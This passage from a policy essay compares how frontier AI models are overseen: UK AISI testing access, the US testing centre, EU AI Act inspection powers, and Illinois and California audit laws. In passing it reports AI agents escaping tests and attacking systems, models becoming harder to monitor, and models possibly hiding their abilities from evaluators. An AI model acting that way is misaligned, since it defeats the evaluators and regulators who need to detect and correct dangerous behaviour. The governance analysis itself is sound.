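Developers have withheld access in the past. Politico reported in April 2024 that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had not yet let the institute test a model before release. By the end of that year, the institute had tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before they came out. In 2025, according to Time magazine, Google shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after releasing it. No refusal in 2026 is publicly known, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the institute's access is under threat because it depends on the companies' goodwill.

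AISI can test open-weight models without the developer's permission, because anyone can download and run them. In 2026 it assessed the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro and found that their hacking ability matched that of closed models released four to seven months earlier. However, AISI can run these tests only after a model's release, which nobody can then reverse.

Ministers have so far kept AISI's role advisory. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether it would get statutory powers, Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI at the point of use. Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, gave a similar answer in the House of Lords that October. The government has since become more open to the idea. AI minister Kanishka Narayan said it would consider legislation to require testing before release if necessary, according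 to ITPro's *UK could consider regulation amidst growing 'rogue AI' concerns*. The European Commission already has legal power to demand access.

In *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a committee of MPs, listed the lack of statutory access to models among ten gaps in UK safeguards. The committee wants a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could pause high-risk training and delay or prohibit a release. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* explains that ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the rules.

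Keeping the tester separate from the regulator has some merit, because developers may speak more freely to AISI's researchers if those researchers can't punish them. If AISI had to tell the regulator everything it learned, developers would have the same reason to be guarded with both. But if AISI could keep findings to itself, the regulator might approve a model that AISI knew to be dangerous. A law could reduce the problem by giving AISI a right of access that didn't depend on good relations with developers, and by requiring it to report serious dangers to the regulator.

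### The American centre

The US equivalent began as the US AI Safety Institute, within the Commerce Department's standards agency. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major models before and after release, and it joined the UK institute in testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and made it industry's main government contact for voluntary testing, with an emphasis on national security threats. It also became responsible for guarding American companies against burdensome foreign regulation, so it has a duty to the companies it tests that AISI doesn't have.

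By late November 2026 it had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts its budget at about $10 million a year, an eighth of AISI's. The two still work together. In the summer they jointly assessed the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

The US government has influence over companies on its own soil even with a small budget. ITPro mentions existing American provisions for testing AI under military rules, which might serve as a fallback if a company refused. A personal blog post, *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), lists the government among Astra's first testers and says the government helped write the rules on access to the biology capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. If that is right, the US government has directly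 helped decide who may use a dangerous capability, whereas AISI's role is to inform.

New legal powers for the centre look unlikely while Trump is president, because he opposes binding rules and overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 members of the House. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 votes it needs to pass the Senate after the Democrats' gains in the November elections, but considers narrower measures more realistic, such as mandatory incident reporting or whistleblower protection.

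### Political direction as a common cause

Public money protects AISI from the pressure of a developer's launch date, but the government controls its budget and remit. A minister who wanted to attract AI investment might prefer to hear less about a certain risk, which could weaken AISI's testing of every developer at once.

The government has already changed the institute's remit. In February 2025 Kyle (2025), then the science secretary, told MPs that the new name, AI Security Institute, better reflected its focus on risks such as weapons, cyber-attacks and crime. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. There were reasonable arguments for concentrating on the gravest dangers, but better hacking tests won't correct a wrong priority. In its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute criticised a partnership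 with the defence ministry's research laboratory, which it saw as part of a turn towards military use of frontier AI. A government that comes to depend on a company's model for defence has a reason to play down the model's faults.

Ministers can also benefit from alarming results. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that AI was at a tipping point. He had seen the Zero Energy findings before AISI published them the next day. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he had also asked AISI to publish its directors' letter about the growing risks. He had promised to put AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's G20 presidency. There is no evidence that he influenced the results. But a tester that supplies evidence for a prime minister's campaign may find it harder to say later that a danger was smaller than it had thought.

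The American case is more awkward because the government has openly taken sides over a developer. According to the blog post, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Axios on 1 September that "we trust Anthropic" because the company had "done what we asked". Two days later a senior Pentagon official said Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon had given it that label in March, after the company refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Lutnick's department is also responsible for the testing centre. If the centre published a harsh or favourable report on Anthropic, readers would have to wonder how much the government's view of the company had influenced it.

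The British and American governments had nearly opposite attitudes to AI risk in late 2026, so a political mistake in one country is less likely to be repeated in the other. That helps only if both can test the same models. Most leading models belong to American companies, and if the US government discouraged those companies from sharing a model abroad, AISI would have no legal means of getting it.

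## The European Commission's power to inspect AI models

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can legally demand access to a closed model, whereas AISI can test one only if the developer agrees. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, the Commission can question any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, inspect the model, and fine the company if it refuses. The Commission's AI Office does most of this work. The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk", the risk of large-scale harm from threats such as cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control. The Act presumes that a model has this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

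These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. By early December, the Commission was publicly known to have used only the mildest one, asking questions.

### From a question to a recall

Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission request the documents that developers must keep, and any other information it needs to judge whether they are complying with the Act. The request must state its purpose, a deadline and the fines for a misleading answer. The AI Office may talk to the developer before the request is sent.

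If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model after consulting a board of member-state representatives. The Office can also start an evaluation to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from its scientific panel of outside experts.

Under *Article 93*, the Commission can then require the developer to reduce a risk if the evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. It can also require the developer to restrict sales of the model, withdraw it or recall it. A developer may offer its own remedies, which the Commission can make binding.

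The Commission can enforce these rules with fines. Article 101 caps them at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. A company can be fined for refusing access even if its model turns out to be safe. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, also lets the Commission keep a model off the market in urgent cases before it opens formal proceedings. The Commission can do this if it makes an initial finding that the developer has broken the law and there is a risk of serious damage. This power appears in the implementing regulation but not in Article 93, so a developer might challenge its legal basis.

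| Power | Condition | Publicly known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Request information | Needed to judge compliance | Requests in late August, and more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November |
| Evaluate a model | Answers are insufficient, or a systemic risk needs investigation | None |
| Require a developer to reduce a risk | An evaluation raises serious concern | None |
| Block a model urgently | Apparent breach and risk of serious damage | None |
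| Restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Necessary and appropriate | None, though a spokesman mentioned it on 11 September |
| Fine a developer | Intentional or negligent breach | None |

### What inspectors can see, and who they are

The implementing regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The regulation lets the Commission demand a model's source code, its weights (the numbers that training produces) and access to the computers that run it. Inspectors can examine and change the model's internal state while using it, and can request every level of access the developer's employees have. METR's embedded team has similar access at Anthropic, but Anthropic granted it by agreement.

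The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs of what the inspectors do. This stops the developer from learning the test questions and tuning its next model to them, but it can also make it harder for staff to notice that a model has escaped a test. AISI caught its own runaway agents through network monitoring, and the Commission would need similar monitoring before it ran hacking tests without the developer's logs.

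AI Office staff can carry out an evaluation, or the Commission can appoint independent experts to do it. It can choose them from the scientific panel or through an open call or procurement. The developer can object to an expert but has no veto. When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider shared owners, managers, staff and resources, and any contracts with the developer or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months.

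That test could raise questions about many of the most experienced evaluators. Irregular and METR, for example, both worked with several developers in 2026. The regulation doesn't automatically exclude either, but the Commission may have to choose between an expert who knows frontier models well and one with no recent ties to the industry.

### The first requests

Before August, the Commission relied on developers' goodwill. In July it depended on negotiated access to American models such as Anthropic's, as Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models*. At the end of that month, OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Commission on their hacking incidents, according to The Financial Express.

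Sources disagree on the date of the first formal requests. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Borak (2026) reported the requests on 26 August.

The Commission sent two sets of letters, according to Mondaq, although news reports often said that it had questioned more than 30 companies about safety. One set asked more than 30 companies about copyright and their training data, because they had not published the required summaries or joined informal talks. The other went to some developers of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests did not go to every developer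 because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

The letters were titled "Simple request for information". A company may ignore a simple request about some other AI products, but under Article 91 the developer of a general-purpose model "shall supply" what the Commission asks for, and Article 101 allows a fine if it doesn't.

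Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had first handed over documents voluntarily and that the AI Office found them insufficient. On 6 November the Commission sent both companies more specific questions about how many incidents had happened, which models had caused them, which had affected Europe and what the companies had changed. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

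Three days later, Virkkunen said that every company had replied to the August requests and that her staff were analysing the answers. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she called information requests the first step and said that investigations were possible.

The Commission may not have full authority over these incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Constantin reports that lawyers think this puts such testing outside the Commission's authority. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were copies of an unreleased research model, but some were copies of a public one, which gives the Commission a stronger case. The exemption does not apply to testing in real-world conditions, but it is unclear whether a test that reaches the internet by accident counts as real-world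 testing.

Stan (2026) says in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. If the lawyers are right, that may be hard to do with models that a company uses only internally. The Commission would then have the least power over these internal models, which are also the ones outsiders know least about.

### Outside evaluators under the Code of Practice

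Virkkunen has said that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to use outside experts. The Act itself requires evaluation and adversarial testing, or red-teaming. The detailed rule on outsiders is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 as a voluntary way to show compliance. Most of the relevant developers have signed it, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Meta declined in 2025, so it would have to show compliance another way.

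A company that signs the Code's safety chapter agrees to have independent outsiders evaluate a model with systemic risk, in addition to its own tests. The evaluators need expertise in the particular risk, experience testing models and adequate information security. They must agree to protect confidential information they receive.

The company has to give evaluators enough access, information, time and computing power. This can include a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible, and data on the model's internal workings. The Code suggests that 20 working days is enough for most evaluations, which is far longer than Irregular usually gets. The company may not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without their permission.

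There are two exceptions. A company can proceed without outsiders if its model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already gone through a full assessment. It can also proceed if it searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 working days, and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

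The first exception depends on the developer's own belief about its model, which an outside check is supposed to test. A developer that wrongly thinks its new model is no better at hacking than the last one may also conclude that it needs no outside evaluator. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but a company that offers little money or a tight schedule will find fewer of them. In both cases the company must justify using the exception in its report to the AI Office, and the Commission can demand the evidence. This makes the exceptions harder to abuse, as long as AI Office staff have time to check.

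The developer still chooses the evaluators under the Code, whereas the Commission appoints any outside experts for an Article 92 evaluation.

### What the Commission has to learn from developers

Developers write the model reports that the AI Office reads. Uuk describes an open letter in which The Future Society, other civil-society groups and researchers including Stuart Russell complained that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results, and to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market.

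The Commission also depends on companies to report incidents. Virkkunen said it had received reports from OpenAI and Anthropic but sometimes learned of incidents from the press. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* quotes her as saying that companies sometimes seem unaware of what their own agents are doing. A reporting duty can't solve that problem. Anthropic, for example, couldn't have reported its January break-in before discovering it in August.

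Staff could tell the Commission about problems their employer has missed or played down. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has opened a whistleblower channel, which gives employees a public body to approach instead of a private evaluator. EU law protects people who report breaches of the Act, but a researcher employed in San Francisco would probably find that protection hard to use. The Act and the implementing regulation give inspectors no express right to interview staff, although such interviews were valuable in the Hugging Face inquiry.

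Employee-level access won't help much if few inspectors can use it. According to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, the AI Office had more than 140 staff before its powers took effect, including over 40 in its safety unit. Most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. AISI has more than twice as many technical staff and doesn't have to enforce a law.

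The scientific panel adds 60 experts, appointed in June for two-year terms (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). Most of them work in academia, according to the Commission, so they can more easily supply specialist knowledge than carry out months of testing. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control and model monitoring. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, advises the AI Office on model testing. The Commission has also used contractors, and in 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety.

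In September the Commission was still building secure facilities where it could test models without relying on developers' claims, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Until the Commission's AI Office has run a difficult evaluation, nobody can know whether it would find a fault that the developer had missed.

### Delay, secrecy and the European market

The Commission has been slow so far. It sent its first requests nearly five weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and its specific questions to the two companies more than fifteen weeks after the disclosure. By then, METR and Redwood's investigators had published their report. A full evaluation would take longer, and the developer gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings before any fine.

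The Commission calls technical dialogue its first tool of choice and says it may use its legal powers where dialogue isn't enough. Dialogue may improve safety faster than a court case when a company cooperates, but it gives an uncooperative company more time. The urgent route could prevent a release in the meantime, if the Commission has enough evidence to use it.

Developers also have good reason to worry about secrets, especially if a model's weights leave the company. The implementing regulation requires experts to keep sensitive information confidential and maintain security protocols, and the Commission must check their security before appointing them. During proceedings, a company can mark information as a business secret, but the Commission has the final say on disclosing it. This role is close to that of the arbitrator Kalkar and colleagues wanted for disputes over redactions. The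 rules don't promise the public a full evaluation report, so inspectors might see far more than METR did at Anthropic while the public learns less.

The objection about market access is harder to answer, because a developer that dislikes inspection could delay a model's release in Europe or withhold it there. The US government could also intervene. In June Anthropic cut access to two powerful models to comply with a US national security order. Virkkunen replied that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" and called for cooperation, according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026). President Trump has threatened tariffs over European technology rules, so the Commission has a reason to hesitate before blocking an American model.

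Supporters of strict enforcement argue in the open letter that it would benefit European companies. Developers would also lose revenue by leaving Europe, which gives the Commission considerable influence over models they want to sell there, but much less over models they only train and test in the United States. If the Commission recalled a dangerous model, European customers would lose access, but the developer could still run it at home, and an agent that escaped a test there could attack a European company.

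## Private auditors under California and Illinois law

In 2026 Illinois and California assigned private auditors some of the checks that the European Commission does itself. An auditor is an outside body that checks a developer's practices against a stated standard and gives a formal opinion. Illinois requires large developers to hire one every year but doesn't license auditors. California will designate and register auditors and let developers choose whether to hire one.

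### What Illinois requires

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois bill, SB 315, on 6 July. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the bill's yearly outside audit as a significant step beyond the laws of California and New York.

The audit rule in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers developers that have trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million the previous year. The computing threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. The law applies to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*.

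From 1 January 2028 these developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in certain kinds of incident. The developers must also report on each new model by the time they release it and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The auditor checks whether they have met these requirements.

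The developer therefore writes much of the standard that the auditor applies. The act lists the topics a framework must cover but leaves the thresholds to the company. If a developer wrongly believed that its models can't hide their abilities during tests, and so required no check for this in its framework, the auditor could still truthfully report full compliance. The same mistake would then have weakened both the company's safeguards and the audit. The audit is better suited to catching a company that skips tests it has promised to run, though it also gives developers a reason to make vague promises, which are harder to break.

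The auditor has more evidence for checking compliance with the rule on misleading statements, because it can read the unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. It could make the kind of comparison that led METR to conclude that Anthropic's public August report understated how much the company's research had sped up. A developer has a defence if its statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

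The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor must have demonstrated competence and experience working with experts in frontier-model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee must not depend on the audit's result. The act doesn't define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether a commercial partnership like Anthropic's with Accenture would disqualify an auditor. The act also doesn't stop a developer from replacing a strict auditor with a more lenient one the next year.

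Auditors have a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, but the developer can require them to read the materials on its premises without taking notes or copies. The act doesn't expressly let auditors interview staff or run the models. Its whistleblower rules protect safety staff who report a danger to the state's emergency management agency, the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager, but they don't name auditors as recipients. An employee who volunteered a worrying fact to an auditor would therefore have no clear protection under the act. An OpenAI researcher described a similar situation when he said the company dismissed him over his contact with METR.

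Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send that copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. It can redact trade secrets and information that affects cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. The two offices can ask for access to the report, but the developer's redactions still apply, so they may see little more than the public does.

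The auditor describes any serious breach and recommends improvements, but the developer can decline to make them, and a bad finding doesn't automatically lead to a penalty. If a developer has broken its own framework, the attorney general can sue it for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These limits are fixed, whereas the EU's rise with a company's turnover. Unlike the European Commission, Illinois can't use the act to take a model off the market.

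### California's designated and registered auditors

California enacted two connected laws on 9 September. Under the first, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency will designate expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". The office of Sen. McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary. The second, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public registry. From 2029, only those on it may sell or carry out audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law.

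| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Above 10²⁶ calculations and $500 million revenue | None has to take part | Any company that buys a covered audit |
| Auditor's official status | None | Designation, under criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Compulsory registration from 1 January 2029 |
| Choice and payment | Developer | The assessed company may pay market rates | The audited company may pay reasonable fees |
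| Inspection | Materials reasonably necessary to judge compliance | No right of access in the law | Internal controls, processes and systems, with no right of access in the law |
| Publication | Summary and redacted report | No duty to publish findings about a developer | Auditor's registration details; the report goes to the audited company |
| Effect of a bad finding on the developer | Possible lawsuit over the breach | None specified | None specified |

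Designation should demand more than registration. The agency must consider whether an applicant has the expertise to assess AI risks and is not controlled by the company it would assess. It will also write procedures for suspending an organisation over conflicts of interest, misleading reports or poor cybersecurity. The criteria for designation don't exist yet, so it is unknown how strict they will be. The working groups that advise on them must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts, so developers will help to set the standards for their own auditors.

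A developer has only modest legal reasons to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues over harm from its model, an audit under a recognised standard is relevant but doesn't settle the case. Legislators dropped a provision in an earlier version of the bill that would have presumed the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. Dropping it removed a strong reason to seek an audit, but it also keeps lenient auditors from selling protection from lawsuits.

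Registration under AB 1405 is mostly a public record, but it comes with rules of conduct. Auditors may not assess their own work. They may not seek a job with the audited company during the audit, and a firm may not assign someone who held a relevant job there in the previous 12 months. The law does not stop an auditor from joining the company the day after the audit ends. Auditors must also list any gaps in the evidence or access they were given. If the company chose to publish the report, readers could use that list to tell whether a clean result was based on incomplete information.

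An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration after being given a chance to correct the problem. Licensed accountants mostly follow their own profession's rules instead, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints about them. This arrangement may attract accounting firms, which have plenty of staff and auditing experience but often know less about frontier models.

California's auditor registry may not cover audits under Illinois law. AB 1405 requires auditors to list the California laws they audit under, which suggests that "state law" in the bill means California law. If so, a developer in San Francisco could use an unregistered auditor for its audit under Illinois law.

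### Federal promises

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it morally binding. A company that dropped its auditor would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure. By contrast, starting in 2028 the Illinois attorney general can sue a developer that skips its audit.

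The FRONTIER Act was still a federal bill, so it placed no duty on developers. If Congress passed a law requiring equivalent or stricter audits than Illinois does, the state's emergency management agency could recognise it, and developers could then satisfy Illinois law by complying with the federal one. The White House Accord would probably not qualify, because it doesn't require anything.

### Licensed private regulators

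Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose a more ambitious role for private bodies in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set required outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It would license private regulators and require companies to buy oversight from one of them. Each regulator would write its own detailed rules and compete for clients, while the government checked whether those clients achieved the required outcomes.

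The case for private regulators is that governments write technical rules slowly and struggle to hire people who understand AI. Private regulators could pay higher salaries and change their methods as models changed. SB 813 borrows the idea of officially approved private bodies, but it does not require developers to hire one, and it leaves out the government's targets.

One objection is that developers will choose the most lenient regulator. A strict regulator would lose clients, and others would become more lenient to avoid the same loss. Supporters reply that the government sets a minimum standard and can withdraw the licence of any private regulator that falls below it. They argue that private regulators could then compete only by finding cheaper or better ways to reach the same result.

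That reply works well if the government can measure the result. A city with thousands of self-driving cars would soon find out which private regulator's clients crashed most often. Catastrophes from frontier AI would hopefully be too rare for such a comparison. Suppose a strict private regulator oversees five developers, each with a 1% chance of a catastrophe per year, and a lax one oversees five with a 5% chance. After five years, the strict regulator has a 78% chance of a clean record, and the lax one still has a 28% chance. A government that relied on these records would probably not see the difference until a catastrophe had happened.

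The government would have to judge private regulators by their work instead, for example by repeating a sample of their tests. It would also need to be willing to withdraw a regulator's licence even when few others could do the work. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper on how such audits could work, estimates that specialist nonprofits and government institutes have only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety evaluation. If one of two or three capable auditors lost its licence, its clients might have nobody to replace it, and both the government and the auditor would know this when the government threatened to withdraw the licence.

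### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) because the word "audit" can describe very different amounts of checking. The levels indicate how much confidence a conclusion deserves. They range from audits in which the auditor mostly trusts the company's account to audits that could detect a well-funded attempt to deceive the auditor.

| Level | Length | Main evidence | What it can miss | Rough cost |
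|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Tests through the developer's interface, some with classifiers off; company documents; a few interviews | Practice that differs from the documents; any concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial access to models' internals; samples of training logs; unredacted safety arguments; interviews across departments | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
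| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to models, staff and decisions; continuous monitoring | Sophisticated deception, such as compromised monitors | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; checks on the hardware; several independent teams; surprise inspections | Wholly new ways to evade checks | Several million dollars a year |

The first two levels differ mainly in how much the auditor verifies for itself. An AAL-1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of tests found no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor would also rerun a sample of the company's own tests, read the records of the decision to release the model, and confirm that the public was using the same model it had examined. These checks could reveal whether the company had reported only its best results.

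At AAL-3, the auditor can examine any system or decision and watches major training runs as they happen. It would also track the company's use of computing power to look for undisclosed runs. At AAL-4, auditors no longer assume that the company is honest or that its monitoring equipment works. They might destroy hardware samples to look for tampering and offer rewards to whistleblowers who reveal hidden computing power. This level could help countries such as the United States and China verify an agreement with each other.

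The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI, and AAL-2 soon for the leading companies. Only AAL-1 was ready to use in January 2026. The paper projected that AAL-2 would become possible by mid-2026, and that the higher levels might be possible in 2027 if serious investment began soon. It describes its cost estimates as very uncertain.

METR's embedded team at Anthropic has broad but incomplete access, which probably places it between AAL-2 and AAL-3. The Illinois act doesn't specify a level. An auditor with unredacted documents could do some of the organisational work of AAL-2. If the courts read "materials" narrowly, however, the auditor would need the developer's consent to test models or interview staff.

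Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for its first failure to have an audit, which is about the paper's estimate for the cost of an AAL-2 audit. A developer that cared only about money could therefore refuse the first year's audit and spend about the same. The $3 million maximum for later violations and the bad publicity make refusal less attractive. Developers are more likely to save money by buying a cheap, shallow audit, and the act's general reference to accepted auditing standards may do little to prevent this while standards for frontier AI are so new.

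Illinois requires only a yearly audit, which also goes out of date. Developers change models, filters and surrounding software throughout the year, and one of these changes could make a favourable conclusion wrong within days. The paper suggests that each conclusion should state what it depends on, such as a particular model version and safety configuration, and should lapse automatically when one of those things changes. Slow-moving matters such as governance could be reviewed yearly, while a new release or a serious incident would trigger a new review.

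### Conflicts of interest and the AEF-1 standard

*Frontier AI Auditing* would bar lead auditors from owning shares in a company they audit. Other team members could own shares if they disclosed them. The paper also recommends cooling-off periods for people who move between an auditor and a company it audits, in either direction. Where a long cooling-off period would exclude too many people, a recent employee of the company could do a narrow technical job on an audit led by someone else.

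An audit firm would also have to separate its audits from any consulting and avoid depending heavily on one client. In other fields, the limit is often 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees from any one client. This is hard to meet with so few frontier developers. A firm that audited five of them for equal fees would have to earn at least half its income elsewhere to keep each within a 10% limit.

The paper, like both states, rejects fees that depend on the audit's result, but it argues that this rule isn't enough because an auditor on a fixed fee may still want next year's contract. It therefore calls for standard contract terms, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and for progress on other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026. It also proposes a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. The nonprofit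 could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, that could gain from this programme. Another works for Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). Not all of the contributors endorse every claim. Their interest in the programme is a reason to examine the proposed demand for audits closely, but it is less of a concern for the independence rules, which would restrict their own organisations.

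Some evaluators have started to write shared rules for themselves. In December 2025 eight organisations, including METR, Transluce and SecureBio, founded the AI Evaluator Forum, which soon issued its first standard, AEF-1. The standard sets conditions for outside evaluations rather than prescribing particular tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that AEF-1 emphasises independence, rules out payment that depends on the findings, and requires evaluators to disclose possible conflicts of interest, such as financial dependence on the developer.

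One advantage of AEF-1 is that developers didn't write it. But a professional standard can't force developers to accept its terms, and an evaluator that insists on them may lose the work to one that doesn't. SecureBio helped found the forum, yet in 2026 it agreed that Anthropic could block publication of its review. The standard could gain more influence in Illinois, where the act requires audits to follow "best practices" and courts or the attorney general might use AEF-1 to decide what those are.

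### The trial in Gujarat

There is little evidence about better ways to choose and pay auditors. The most useful comes from a two-year randomized trial on industrial pollution in India, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013).

The state of Gujarat required certain plants to have their pollution audited every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The state certified auditors and could disqualify them for false reports, so they already faced a version of the threat that Hadfield's supporters rely on. Auditors still reported false readings, many of them just below the legal limit. Among plants under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% broke the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59% did.

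The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 plants. They randomly selected about half of these for a new system with four changes:

- the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random;
- a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, which was higher than many had been charging;
- independent engineers returned to a random sample of plants to repeat the auditors' measurements, a procedure called back-checking;
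- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants also cut their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which the regulator was most likely to punish.

The trial introduced all of its changes together, so it can't show how much any one of them would achieve alone. Random assignment meant that an auditor couldn't win clients by being lenient. Central payment removed the plant's power over the fee, the higher fee made a proper visit affordable, and back-checks made lying risky. The original auditors were probably not just incompetent, since some of them worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one.

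Much of the reasoning should apply to AI. In any industry, an auditor chosen by lot has no reason to please the company it audits in the hope of being rehired. An AI developer is also at least as able as a chemical plant to reward a friendly auditor, because it can offer future access and jobs as well as fees.

Back-checks will be harder for AI audits than for Gujarat's pollution audits, where a second engineer could measure the dust from the same chimney and expect a similar number. A second AI team can expose invented or careless results by rerunning a test or rereading a sample of transcripts. It can't so easily check a judgement that a model is unlikely to deceive its developers, and two teams with the same training might make the same mistake. Gujarat's auditors also measured pollution against limits set by the state, whereas Illinois auditors will largely apply rules written by the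 developer, and an honest audit can't make up for weak rules.

The effect on pollution also depended on the regulator. Plants had reason to clean up because an honest report could lead to punishment, even closure. In Illinois, an honest report might lead to a $1 million fine and bad publicity, so better auditors alone would probably change developers' behaviour less.

Enron, an American energy company, had nearly the opposite arrangement. It chose its auditor, Arthur Andersen, and paid it about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and it destroyed documents as investigators closed in. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and Andersen gave up its audit practice the following year. Losing its licences punished the firm, but too late to protect Enron's investors. The case shows that a famous firm with a great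 deal to lose may still go along with an important client, though one case can't prove that the fees caused the failure.

### Who should choose and pay

Having the audited company pay its auditor is the easiest system to start, and both states allow it. Funding grows with demand for audits and requires no new public budget. The auditor's conflict of interest is greatest when the company also chooses the auditor. Illinois lets developers do this, whereas banks can't choose their examiners.

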